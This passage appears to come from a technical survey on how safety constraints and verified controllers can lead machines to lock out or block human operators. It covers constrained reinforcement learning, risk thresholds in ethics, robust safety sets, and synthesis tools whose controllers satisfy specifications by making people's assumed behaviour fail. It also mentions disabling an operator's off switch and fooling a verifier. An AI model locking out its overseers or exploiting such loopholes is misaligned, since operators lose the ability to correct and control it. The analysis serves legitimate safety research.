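*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves that, for randomised policies, either the constraint's Lagrange multiplier is zero or the optimal policy meets the constraint exactly, provided that at least one policy does better than the constraint requires. Under a similar condition, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that the best attainable reward is the same whether one imposes the constraint or adds it to the objective with the right multiplier.

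A binding constraint therefore acts locally like an objective. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that every optimal permitted policy also maximises the task reward plus a weighted constraint term. If the owners raise δ from 0.90 to 0.91, the controller gives up another 0.12 of reward and locks the operator out 57% of the time instead of 51%. It trades the operator's access for recoverability at a definite rate, as it would if recoverability were part of its objective.

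The constraint differs from a fixed penalty in two ways. At a penalty of 12.3, always leaving access open does as well as the lottery but fails the check, so an agent that knew only the penalty might break the constraint. The penalty that matches the constraint also changes with the task. If the owners valued open access at 1,000 instead of 10, a controller with a fixed penalty of 12.3 would leave access open every time. Under the constraint, the matching penalty rises to about 6,100, and the controller still locks the operator out 51% of the time. People like hard constraints because no reward can outweigh them, but this also means that the owners can't protect the operator's access by valuing it more.

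A high price also doesn't mean that the controller takes a lot of control. With the same rewards of 10 and 8, a run of 11 periods has a price of 21.3 and a 5% chance of a lockout. A run of 100 periods has a price of 3.7 and a 99% chance of a lockout.

*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* also proves that a policy can beat the best permitted reward by at most λ times the amount by which it breaks the constraint, which limits what a controller can gain by cheating. In the 20-period run, each percentage point of undetected violation can add at most 0.12 to the reward. Oddly, a controller that fooled the verifier here would do so to leave the operator's access open.

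### Risks that are acceptable one at a time

The same arithmetic arises in moral philosophy, in the question of how to follow an absolute prohibition without knowing which acts would break it. Jackson and Smith (2006) raised the problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* with a case about two skiers, which Tarsney describes as follows in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. The skiers are heading down separate paths, and each will trigger an avalanche that kills ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. The marksman's moral theory forbids killing an innocent person but requires killing a deliberate murderer to protect others, and the marksman doesn't know whether either skier realises what is about to happen.

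Suppose the prohibition applies when the chance that a skier is innocent exceeds 10%, and each skier independently has a 9% chance of being innocent. The marksman should then shoot the skier on the left and should also shoot the skier on the right. But shooting both carries a 17% chance of killing at least one innocent person, so the marksman should not shoot both.

Open access at the plant works the same way. One period carries a 1% risk, well within the 10% allowance, but eleven periods together carry a 10.5% risk.

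Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that an absolute rule gets into trouble wherever one sets the limit. Each choice has a counterpart at the plant:

| Tolerated risk of a violation | Huemer's objection | Result at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| None | The rule forbids almost everything | No policy passes |
| Anything short of certainty | The rule almost never applies | Every policy passes |
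| Up to a threshold | Two permitted acts can make a forbidden pair | Open access passes for 10 periods but not 11 |

Huemer's example is criminal punishment. If each conviction carries a 1% chance of punishing an innocent person, then after 69 convictions a court has more likely than not punished at least one. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to punish the innocent might accept each conviction on its own but still have to reject the court's convictions as a whole.

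A more sophisticated threshold would not help. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves that a theory that judges each act by its own risk, permitting some risks and forbidding others, cannot always give the same verdict on a course of conduct described as one act and as a series of acts. The rules that avoid this inconsistency compare the available acts with one another. Under one of them, an agent maximises the expected rightness of its conduct and considers good results only to break ties. If rightness at the plant means keeping it restorable, this rule makes restorability an objective again, and the controller locks the operator out from the start. Under Lee-Stronach's other rule, the agent gives good results a limited weight and then maximises expected value, so this rule has no fixed threshold either.

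Tarsney keeps the threshold but applies it only to single choices. A person who accepts a constraint against lying shouldn't lie now even to avoid telling five equally bad lies later. On this view, then, each choice is assessed separately, with no further verdict on the combination, so the marksman may shoot both skiers. Tarsney accepts that this has a drawback when one bullet would hit both skiers and separate shots are impossible. The marksman then faces a single choice with a 17% risk, which the constraint forbids, although it would permit the same bullet if separate shots were available.

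The same oddity would arise at the plant. A controller that made a new choice each period could leave access open forever, but one that had to commit to a 20-period schedule in advance would have to include a chance of a lockout, even though open access carries the same risk in both cases.

The threshold also needs a justification, since raising δ from 0.90 to 0.91 would rule out open access over ten periods. Tarsney derives a threshold from stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. If keeping a duty is better than any ordinary benefit and breaking it is worse than any ordinary loss, then in the simplest cases the morally safe act dominates the risky one exactly when the risk of a violation is at least one half.

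Open access would satisfy a limit of one half for 68 periods. But Tarsney concedes that this limit looks far too lax for grave duties, such as the duty not to punish the innocent, and presents it as a minimum to which stricter principles could be added. The derivation also compares a risky act with one that is certain to be permissible, and in the plant case no act is certain to be safe.

### Whose mistakes count

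All these ways of adding up risk favour a lockout only if the operator's mistakes count against the controller. The table compares three constraints, taking inaction to mean leaving access open:

| What the constraint requires | 10 periods | 11 to 105 periods | 106 periods or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant stays restorable with probability at least 0.90 | Open access and a lockout both pass | Some chance of a lockout is required | No policy passes |
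| The operator can force a return with probability at least 0.90 | Open access passes and a lockout fails | No policy passes | No policy passes |
| The controller adds no risk relative to inaction | Both pass | Both pass | Both pass |

Under the operator-forced constraint, a lockout always fails, so open access gives the best possible score, which drops below 0.90 in the eleventh period. This constraint never requires control over the operator, but it can't be met in a long run.

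The two probability thresholds also fail differently under a shield that falls back on the least risky actions, like Pranger and Könighofer's. The fallback after 105 periods is a lockout if risk means losing the plant, but it is open access if risk means that the operator can no longer force a return. The owners can address the failure by shortening the run, lowering δ or helping the operator make fewer mistakes. Halving the operator's error rate to 0.5% would let open access pass for 21 periods.

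Pranger and Könighofer's software could express both versions, because it lets a formula name the players who act together and treats the rest as opponents. A normal shield treats people as the AI's opponents, while the operator-forced constraint treats the AI as the opponent of those people.

The third constraint compares the controller's policy π with doing nothing:

ρ(π) ≥ ρ(do nothing)

Leaving access open meets the constraint exactly, and a lockout exceeds it, so the constraint neither requires nor forbids a lockout. Doing nothing always meets the constraint, so it can't become impossible to satisfy.

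This is the closest of the three to Nozick's limits on a person's own acts. Under the plain threshold, by contrast, the controller accepts a locked plant's 0.1% risk per period to avoid the larger risk from the operator's mistakes.

However, a lot depends on what counts as doing nothing. If the door is locked by default and the controller has to let the operator in each morning, doing nothing locks the operator out. Letting the operator in raises the risk from 0.1% to 1%, so the constraint forbids it.

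The same reversal can happen partway through a run. Suppose the verifier compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on, and the lock stays closed until the controller opens it. In the first period, the constraint allows the controller to lock the operator out, but doesn't require it, because a lockout adds no risk. In the second period, doing nothing means staying locked, so reopening the lock would add risk, and the constraint forbids it from then on. Comparing the whole run with one in which the controller never acted avoids this, because the operator keeps access in that run.

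Comparing total risk with the risk of doing nothing gives the controller another incentive to lock the operator out. Over 20 periods, a lockout raises the plant's return probability from 0.818 to 0.980. The controller could then use a production method with a 16% chance of wrecking the plant and still keep total risk no higher than if it had done nothing. If that method earned enough, the controller would lock the operator out in order to use it. The designer can prevent this by counting every risk the controller adds and giving no credit for risks it removes, just as relative reachability gives no credit for gains in reachability.

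### Guarding against everything a person could do

Probabilities at least distinguish a careful operator from a careless one. Many guarantees in robotics instead treat every action a person could take, however unlikely, as a disturbance that the machine must withstand.

The mathematics comes from the study of systems that must stay within limits. In viability theory, the viability kernel contains every state from which at least one course of events stays within the limits forever. *SHARP* (2021), a paper on planning for robots that interact with people, uses a stricter, robust version. It defines a robust controlled-invariant set as one that a suitable control policy never leaves, whatever the person does within a given set of actions. The winning region for the hot-water tank is the largest such set without failures. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*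 (2026) calls this the maximal robust safe set.

Suppose the plant's controller never makes mistakes, but an operator with access can wreck the plant. The state with open access is in the viability kernel because nothing goes wrong if the operator is careful, but it isn't in the robust set because the operator might be careless. Only the locked state is robustly safe, so a controller that must guarantee robust safety has to lock the operator out in the first period, even if the operator would make a mistake only once in a billion years.

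Bajcsy and Fisac (*Human-AI Safety*, 2024) propose extending such guarantees from robots to AI systems in general. They treat people's values as an objective and their critical needs as hard constraints, and they want safety to hold for "any conceivable human behavior". As with the shield for the hot-water tank, the AI plays against an imaginary opponent, which here chooses the person's actions. A safety filter lets the AI pursue its task as long as a fallback policy could still win the game after the AI's next action.

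Bajcsy and Fisac's ideal filter restricts the AI as little as possible, but it doesn't limit restrictions on the person, whom it treats only as a source of actions to guard against. A designer could correct this by counting the operator's loss of access as a failure. But if the operator could still take any action, keeping access open would risk one of the other failures, and locking the operator out would be a failure too, so no state would be safe.

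Designers can instead narrow the set of human actions to guard against. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that one might exclude reckless behaviour, such as someone doing harm while aware of the consequences. That wouldn't help the plant's operator, who makes honest mistakes. Excluding mistakes as well would permit open access, but the assumption that none occur would be false in 1% of periods. For driving, *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (2021) assumes that people take a safe action, such as braking, when they can't otherwise be sure of safety. Without such an assumption, staying safe around a driver who wanted a crash would be impossible or would require an enormous distance.

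The actions an AI has to guard against can also depend on what the AI does. In one of Bajcsy and Fisac's examples, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot just recommends a bowl, the child might put a metal one in the microwave. The chatbot can prevent the accident by specifying a microwave-safe bowl. This influence is harmless, but the AI meets its constraint by changing what a person will do.

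Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, built a robot that uses influence deliberately. In a simulation, a robot arm and a human arm each reach for one of two mugs and two bottles, without knowing which the other wants. The simulated person tries to take a different type of object from the robot, so if the robot clearly goes for a mug, the person tends to switch to a bottle. The robot predicts which actions are likely given its own plan and guards against the worst of those. Over 1,000 trials per method, the results were:

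| What the robot guards against | Collisions | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything the person could do | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 seconds |
| Likely actions, ignoring the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 seconds |
| Likely actions, given the robot's plan | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 seconds |

Using influence took about a quarter less time than guarding against everything, with slightly more collisions. The simulated person was programmed to give way, so the experiment doesn't measure how real people would respond. But it shows that a planner can find and use influence over a person to stay within a safety constraint. The plant's controller might similarly lower the risk by discouraging the operator from logging in, without locking them out.

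A controller can also intervene in single actions. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a safety filter for AI-assisted motorsport that changes the human driver's actions as little as possible. At the plant, a similar filter would block only the commands that would wreck the plant, which would reduce the risk and leave the operator most of their access. It would still overrule the operator, and it would have to let through a command to shut down the controller.

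Whether a worst-case guarantee leads a machine to control people or simply cannot be met depends on what the machine can do. *Adapting to the Behavior of Environments with Bounded Memory* (Raju, Ehlers and Topcu, 2021) describes a robot that must keep away from a person in a shared workspace and also spend two steps in a row at a charging station. A software search for a controller finds that none exists, because the person can always move into the robot's lane and force it to back away. The robot cannot keep the person out, but if it could lock the door, the same search would find a controller that did so.

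Raju and colleagues propose requiring the robot to succeed only against people whose behaviour is simple. A person who follows a fixed pattern with three memory states can block at most two of the three stations, so the robot can watch, learn which one stays free and charge there. With four memory states, the person can block all three. The more common remedy is to write assumptions about people's behaviour into the specification, but that gives the controller an incentive to make the assumptions false.

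## Verified controllers that meet their specification by blocking others

If a specification assumes that people behave in a certain way, a controller can satisfy it by preventing them from doing so. This has happened in reactive synthesis, a branch of computer science in which software builds a controller from a logical specification. The software has no reward function. It either finds a controller that meets the specification in every case or reports that none exists.

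### Assumptions and guarantees

Few controllers can succeed whatever happens around them, so designers make an assumption about the environment, which means everything the controller doesn't decide, including what people do. The specification then has the form

assumption → guarantee

which means that the guarantee must hold whenever the assumption does. In logic, an "if … then" statement is true when its first part is false. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, show the consequence with a table in which 1 is success and 0 is failure:

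| | Assumption fails | Assumption holds |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee fails | 1 | 0 |
| Guarantee holds | 1 | 1 |

They compare this to a football coach who promises the team's owners a win, on the assumption that no player gets injured during the match. The coach can keep the promise by working hard to win, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

Software can meet its specification in the same way. Suppose a designer requires a controller to eventually grant every request, assuming that requests keep coming forever and that nobody repeats a request before the controller has granted the last one. A controller that never grants anything meets this specification, because after the first request, the next one either comes too early or never comes, and either case violates the designer's assumptions.

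### Two robots in a maze

Majumdar and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two robots on a grid of six cells. The software controls robot A, while robot B is part of the environment.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper row | Goal of A | Free | Goal of B |
| Lower row | Goal and start of B | Free | Goal and start of A |

Walls separate the upper and lower cells on the left and right, so a robot can change rows only in the middle. The robots move at most one step at a time and can't share a cell. Robot A must visit both of its goals again and again. It couldn't do this if B stayed in the middle, so the designer assumes B also keeps visiting both of its own goals.

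In the solution the designer has in mind, robot A gives way to B. A waits in its corner until B has moved to the upper row, then enters the middle. When B reaches its upper goal, A moves up and across to its own. They return the same way.

When Majumdar and colleagues gave the problem to the synthesis tool slugs, it produced a different plan. If B goes to the upper row, A drives to B's lower goal and stays there forever. If B doesn't set off at once, A parks in the middle and traps B in its starting corner. Either way, B can no longer keep visiting both goals, so the assumption fails and A meets its specification without ever reaching its own upper goal.

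*Synthesizing Cooperative Reactive Mission Plans* (Ehlers, Könighofer and Bloem, 2015) describes a robot that has to patrol between two places without colliding with a moving obstacle, which may be a human. The designer assumes that the obstacle will eventually move away after being next to the robot for a long time. When the obstacle stands in a corner, the robot often goes over and pens it in instead of continuing its patrol. The obstacle then can't move away, so the assumption fails and the robot no longer has to patrol.

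### Why the software chooses to block

The standard algorithm works on a graph of all positions, where a position records where both robots are. With one goal and one assumption, it computes

νZ. μY. νX. [(G ∩ Pre(Z)) ∪ Pre(Y) ∪ (not A ∩ Pre(X))]

Here G is the set of positions where the controlled robot is at its goal, and A is the set where the assumption is being met. Pre(S) contains the positions from which the controller can force the next position to be in S. The symbol ν means that the algorithm starts with all positions and removes those that fail the condition, and μ means that it starts with none and adds those that pass. The three sets have different roles:

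- **Z** contains the positions from which the controller can still win.
- **Y** grows outwards from the goal, so positions added earlier are closer to it.
- **X** contains waiting positions, where the controller can stay for as long as the assumption goes unmet.

The trouble comes from X, because a robot waiting for a door that will open and a robot holding the door shut both qualify as waiting. Ehlers and colleagues explain that the software then builds the controller from the moves it found earliest, without favouring moves that lead towards the goal. In an example from Majumdar and colleagues, a state that leads to the goal and a state that blocks the environment receive the same rank.

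The choice to block is therefore more like a bad tie-break than a drive for control. The parked robot doesn't collect resources or use its freedom of movement, so its behaviour isn't what the theorems about reward maximisers describe. But it shows that a selection rule can take away another party's options even when it isn't asked to maximise anything. A preference for simple controllers would make blocking more likely, because the blocking plan for the small maze needs 10 internal states, while a plan that doesn't block the other robot needs 46.

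### Requiring that the other party can still succeed

Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement they call non-conflictingness. Whatever has happened so far, the environment must still have some way to meet its assumption. They note that this has the form AG EF, like the weakest definition of recoverability, but with the assumption in place of the home states.

The condition is stronger here than when a verifier applies it to a model in which the controller might do anything, because the controller's policy is already fixed and only the environment's behavior can vary. If B can reach its goal only after A moves, and A's policy is never to move, the condition fails.

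To find such controllers, the new algorithm computes a fourth set, W, inside the other three:

νZ. μY. νX. μW. [(G ∩ Pre(Z)) ∪ Pre(Y) ∪ (not A ∩ Some(W) ∩ Pre(W ∪ (X without A)))]

Some(W) contains the positions from which at least one available move, by either the controller or the environment, leads into W. W starts with the positions that already lead to the goal and grows backwards from them. A waiting position now qualifies only if a path to the controller's goal still exists. Each waiting position has a rank based on its distance from the goal, and the controller always chooses a move that lowers the rank. The environment can raise the rank again, but the controller can't end up waiting in a position with no path to its goal.

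This keeps open a path to the controller's own goal, but that path doesn't always lead to the other party's goal. The method guarantees non-conflictingness only if the controller can't keep reaching its goals unless the assumption also holds. When this condition fails, Majumdar and colleagues add the assumption to the controller's goals. "If A, then G" and "if A, then both G and A" are logically equivalent, so the same runs count as successes, but the software now has to search for paths to both.

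They tested the old and new algorithms on five mazes:

| Maze (columns × rows) | States, standard | Time, standard | States, non-conflicting | Time, non-conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 | Under 1 s | 46 | Under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 | Under 1 s | 1,401 | 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 | 21 s | 5,799 | 201 s |
| 25 × 2 | 94 | Under 1 s | 2,144 | 4 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 | Under 1 s | 14,259 | 32 s |

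The standard algorithm produced a blocking controller every time, and the new one never did. However, the new algorithm was about ten times slower and its controllers were much larger. Much of the size difference arises because a controller that parks the robot is simpler than one that takes turns. When Majumdar and colleagues made blocking impossible by letting the other robot jump over the controlled one, the standard algorithm's controller for the 3 × 20 maze grew to 3,926 states, compared with 6,000 for the new algorithm's controller.

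Ehlers and colleagues had earlier developed a similar method. Their controller may corner the obstacle temporarily, but it must always leave open some continuation in which both parties succeed. It also may not leave the environment without a permitted move. On a 32 × 32 grid, the standard method took about 28 seconds and theirs took 464. When no cooperative controller exists from the starting position, they suggest using an ordinary one and switching to a cooperative one if the run reaches a position that allows it.

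The other party may still be unable to use the way to succeed that it has been left. Majumdar and colleagues imagine that robot B has to return to its lower goal to recharge before it can continue to the upper one. Robot A blocks the passage behind B while waiting for B to move on. A passes the test because the path to the upper goal is open, but B can't reach that goal without recharging.

### If operators follow procedure

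So far, the plant's recoverability constraint has counted every operator mistake. An owner who wanted to keep access open might replace it with "if operators follow procedure, the plant stays recoverable". This sounds fairer to the controller, but it creates the coach's loophole, because the controller could satisfy the new constraint by preventing operators from following procedure.

Suppose the procedure requires the operator to log in and inspect the plant. If the controller locks the operator out, the operator can't do the inspections, so the assumption fails and the specification is met. The earlier lockouts at least made the plant safer, but this one would satisfy the specification even if the controller then ruined the plant.

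How much the controller can get away with depends on the wording. The maze belongs to a common class of specifications called GR(1), short for generalised reactivity of rank 1. Under its usual rules, as Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, the controller must respect every prohibition for as long as the environment respects its own. It can't excuse a breach by arranging for the environment to fail at some later time. Applied to the plant, this gives:

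| Assumption about the operator | Effect of a permanent lockout |
|---|---|
| The operator keeps inspecting the plant, with no deadline | The controller must still never make the plant impossible to restore, but no longer has to keep returning it to working order |
| The operator inspects the plant in every period | The first missed inspection releases the controller from all its duties |

Without a deadline, the operator never definitely fails, so the prohibition on ruining the plant stays in force. Adding a deadline gives the controller more to gain from a lockout, even though it looks like the more careful way to write a procedure. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) point out in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* that a controller of this kind may behave arbitrarily once an assumption has failed.

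The non-conflicting requirement would rule out the permanent lockout in both rows, because the operator must always still be able to follow the procedure. It wouldn't protect the operator in every way that matters:

- If the procedure has no deadline, the controller could lock the operator out for a year, as long as its policy is to reopen access eventually.
- The requirement covers only what the procedure mentions. If that is inspection, the controller could disable the operator's off switch and still pass.
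- As with the robot that needs to recharge, the controller could leave open only a version of the procedure that no real operator could carry out.

These examples show that blocking can arise without maximisation, but not that it is typical. Majumdar and colleagues designed their mazes so that blocking was possible. They also ran both algorithms on three standard problems whose specifications contained only prohibitions, as is usual for the problems from which shields are built. The algorithms produced identical controllers for the problems that had a solution.

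Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, examined 79 specifications and found that leaving room for a controller to block others was "a common problem". The finding doesn't show how often the resulting controllers do so, and it concerns software that searches a small, fully known model. A language model whose plans go through a verifier might never look for such a loophole, but the verifier would pass a plan that used one.

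### Finding the flaw before building the controller

A designer can test for the loophole by removing the controller's prohibitions, replacing its guarantee with one that is impossible to fulfil, and checking whether the controller can still win. If it can, it must do so by making the assumption fail. *Spectra* (2019), which describes a language and tools for writing specifications, includes a check of this kind. The tools can show how a controller would defeat the assumptions and identify a smallest set of assumptions responsible. At the plant, the check would flag the inspections once the model included the lock.

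Conner and colleagues build such a check into software that produces controllers for real robots, including a quadcopter. They also inspect each finished controller, because a satisfiable specification can still produce a controller that doesn't do its job. In their tests, one way of writing the assumption that a retried action will eventually succeed produced controllers that got stuck in loops and could never reach the goal. The software won't deploy such a controller. But it uses the check on the assumptions only for diagnosis, and inspecting the finished controller doesn't establish that the other party can always succeed.

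### Better assumptions

Designers can also choose an assumption that the controller can't break. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, require that the environment be able to meet the assumption whatever the controller does. "The operator inspects the plant in every period" fails this test because the controller can prevent the inspection, while "Whenever the operator has access, the operator follows the procedure" passes. Locking the operator out makes the second assumption trivially true instead of false, so the controller still has to keep the plant recoverable. But the assumption doesn't protect the operator's access, and a lockout may still be the easiest way to keep the plant safe.

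An assumption can pass this test and still take control away from people. Chatterjee and colleagues discuss a controller that must eventually grant every request, but must not grant one immediately after it receives a "cancel" signal. No controller can do this if somebody sends "cancel" constantly. The simplest repair is to assume that nobody ever sends it, but the software would then build a controller that ignores the signal. Chatterjee and colleagues prefer the weaker assumption that the cancelling eventually stops while a request is waiting. But they show that a single weakest sufficient assumption doesn't always exist, and that finding one can be computationally hard.

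Georgescu and colleagues warn that designers may choose assumptions because they make synthesis succeed, not because they are true. Their software repairs a specification after an assumption has failed in use. In one example, a device shares a communication channel between two users and must not grant access while a third party has switched the device off. The original specification assumes that the device is never off. When the device was switched off, an earlier repair method deleted both this assumption and the rule against granting access while off. Assuming instead that the device always comes back on eventually would have kept every guarantee. If a plant's operator has a stop button, the controller would still have to obey it after the second kind of repair, but not after the first.

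### Scoring cooperation

Bloem and colleagues suggest that a good controller should do more than satisfy the implication. It should also cooperate, keep trying in situations where it can't be sure of success, and do as well as possible when the assumption fails. They illustrate cooperation with different scores:

| | Assumption fails | Assumption holds |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee fails | 0 | 0.25 |
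| Guarantee holds | 0.75 | 1 |

The robot that parks forever now gets the worst score instead of full marks. Only the order of the scores matters. But a ranking of outcomes brings back an objective, and this one rewards a controller for getting the operator to follow the procedure, whether it lets the operator comply or forces them to. Non-conflictingness avoids this problem because it requires only that compliance remain possible.

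Later work has mostly developed that idea. Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert (2024), in *Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications*, show how to build controllers that never prevent the environment from meeting an assumption, even when the specification allows it. *Faster and Smaller Solutions of Obliging Games* (2024) studies a more general version, in which a controller must guarantee one objective while always leaving it possible for the controller and environment together to achieve another.

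A controller that never blocks others may still stop working once someone else breaks an assumption. In *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026) try to solve both this problem and the blocking itself. In their example, a vacuum-cleaning robot must keep visiting every room, provided that every door keeps opening. The robot could meet this specification by blocking one door forever. A robot that blocks no doors could still stop cleaning altogether if one door stayed shut.

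Combining the two requirements in one fixed controller takes an enormous amount of computation. Krishna and colleagues instead prepare a separate strategy for every subset of the assumptions. Each strategy leaves the environment free to meet all the assumptions, and fulfils as many guarantees as possible if only that subset holds. As it runs, the robot estimates from past behaviour which doors keep opening, and increasingly uses the strategy for the matching subset. In their tests, it settled on the right strategy within a few hundred steps.

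At the plant, a controller of this kind would keep doing what it could if the operator skipped one type of inspection, and it would leave the operator free to resume. The proof that it settles on the right strategy requires that, as long as the controller blocks nobody, its behaviour does not affect which assumptions the other party ends up meeting. This may be true of doors, but operators might stop inspecting a plant because they notice that the controller keeps working without inspections.
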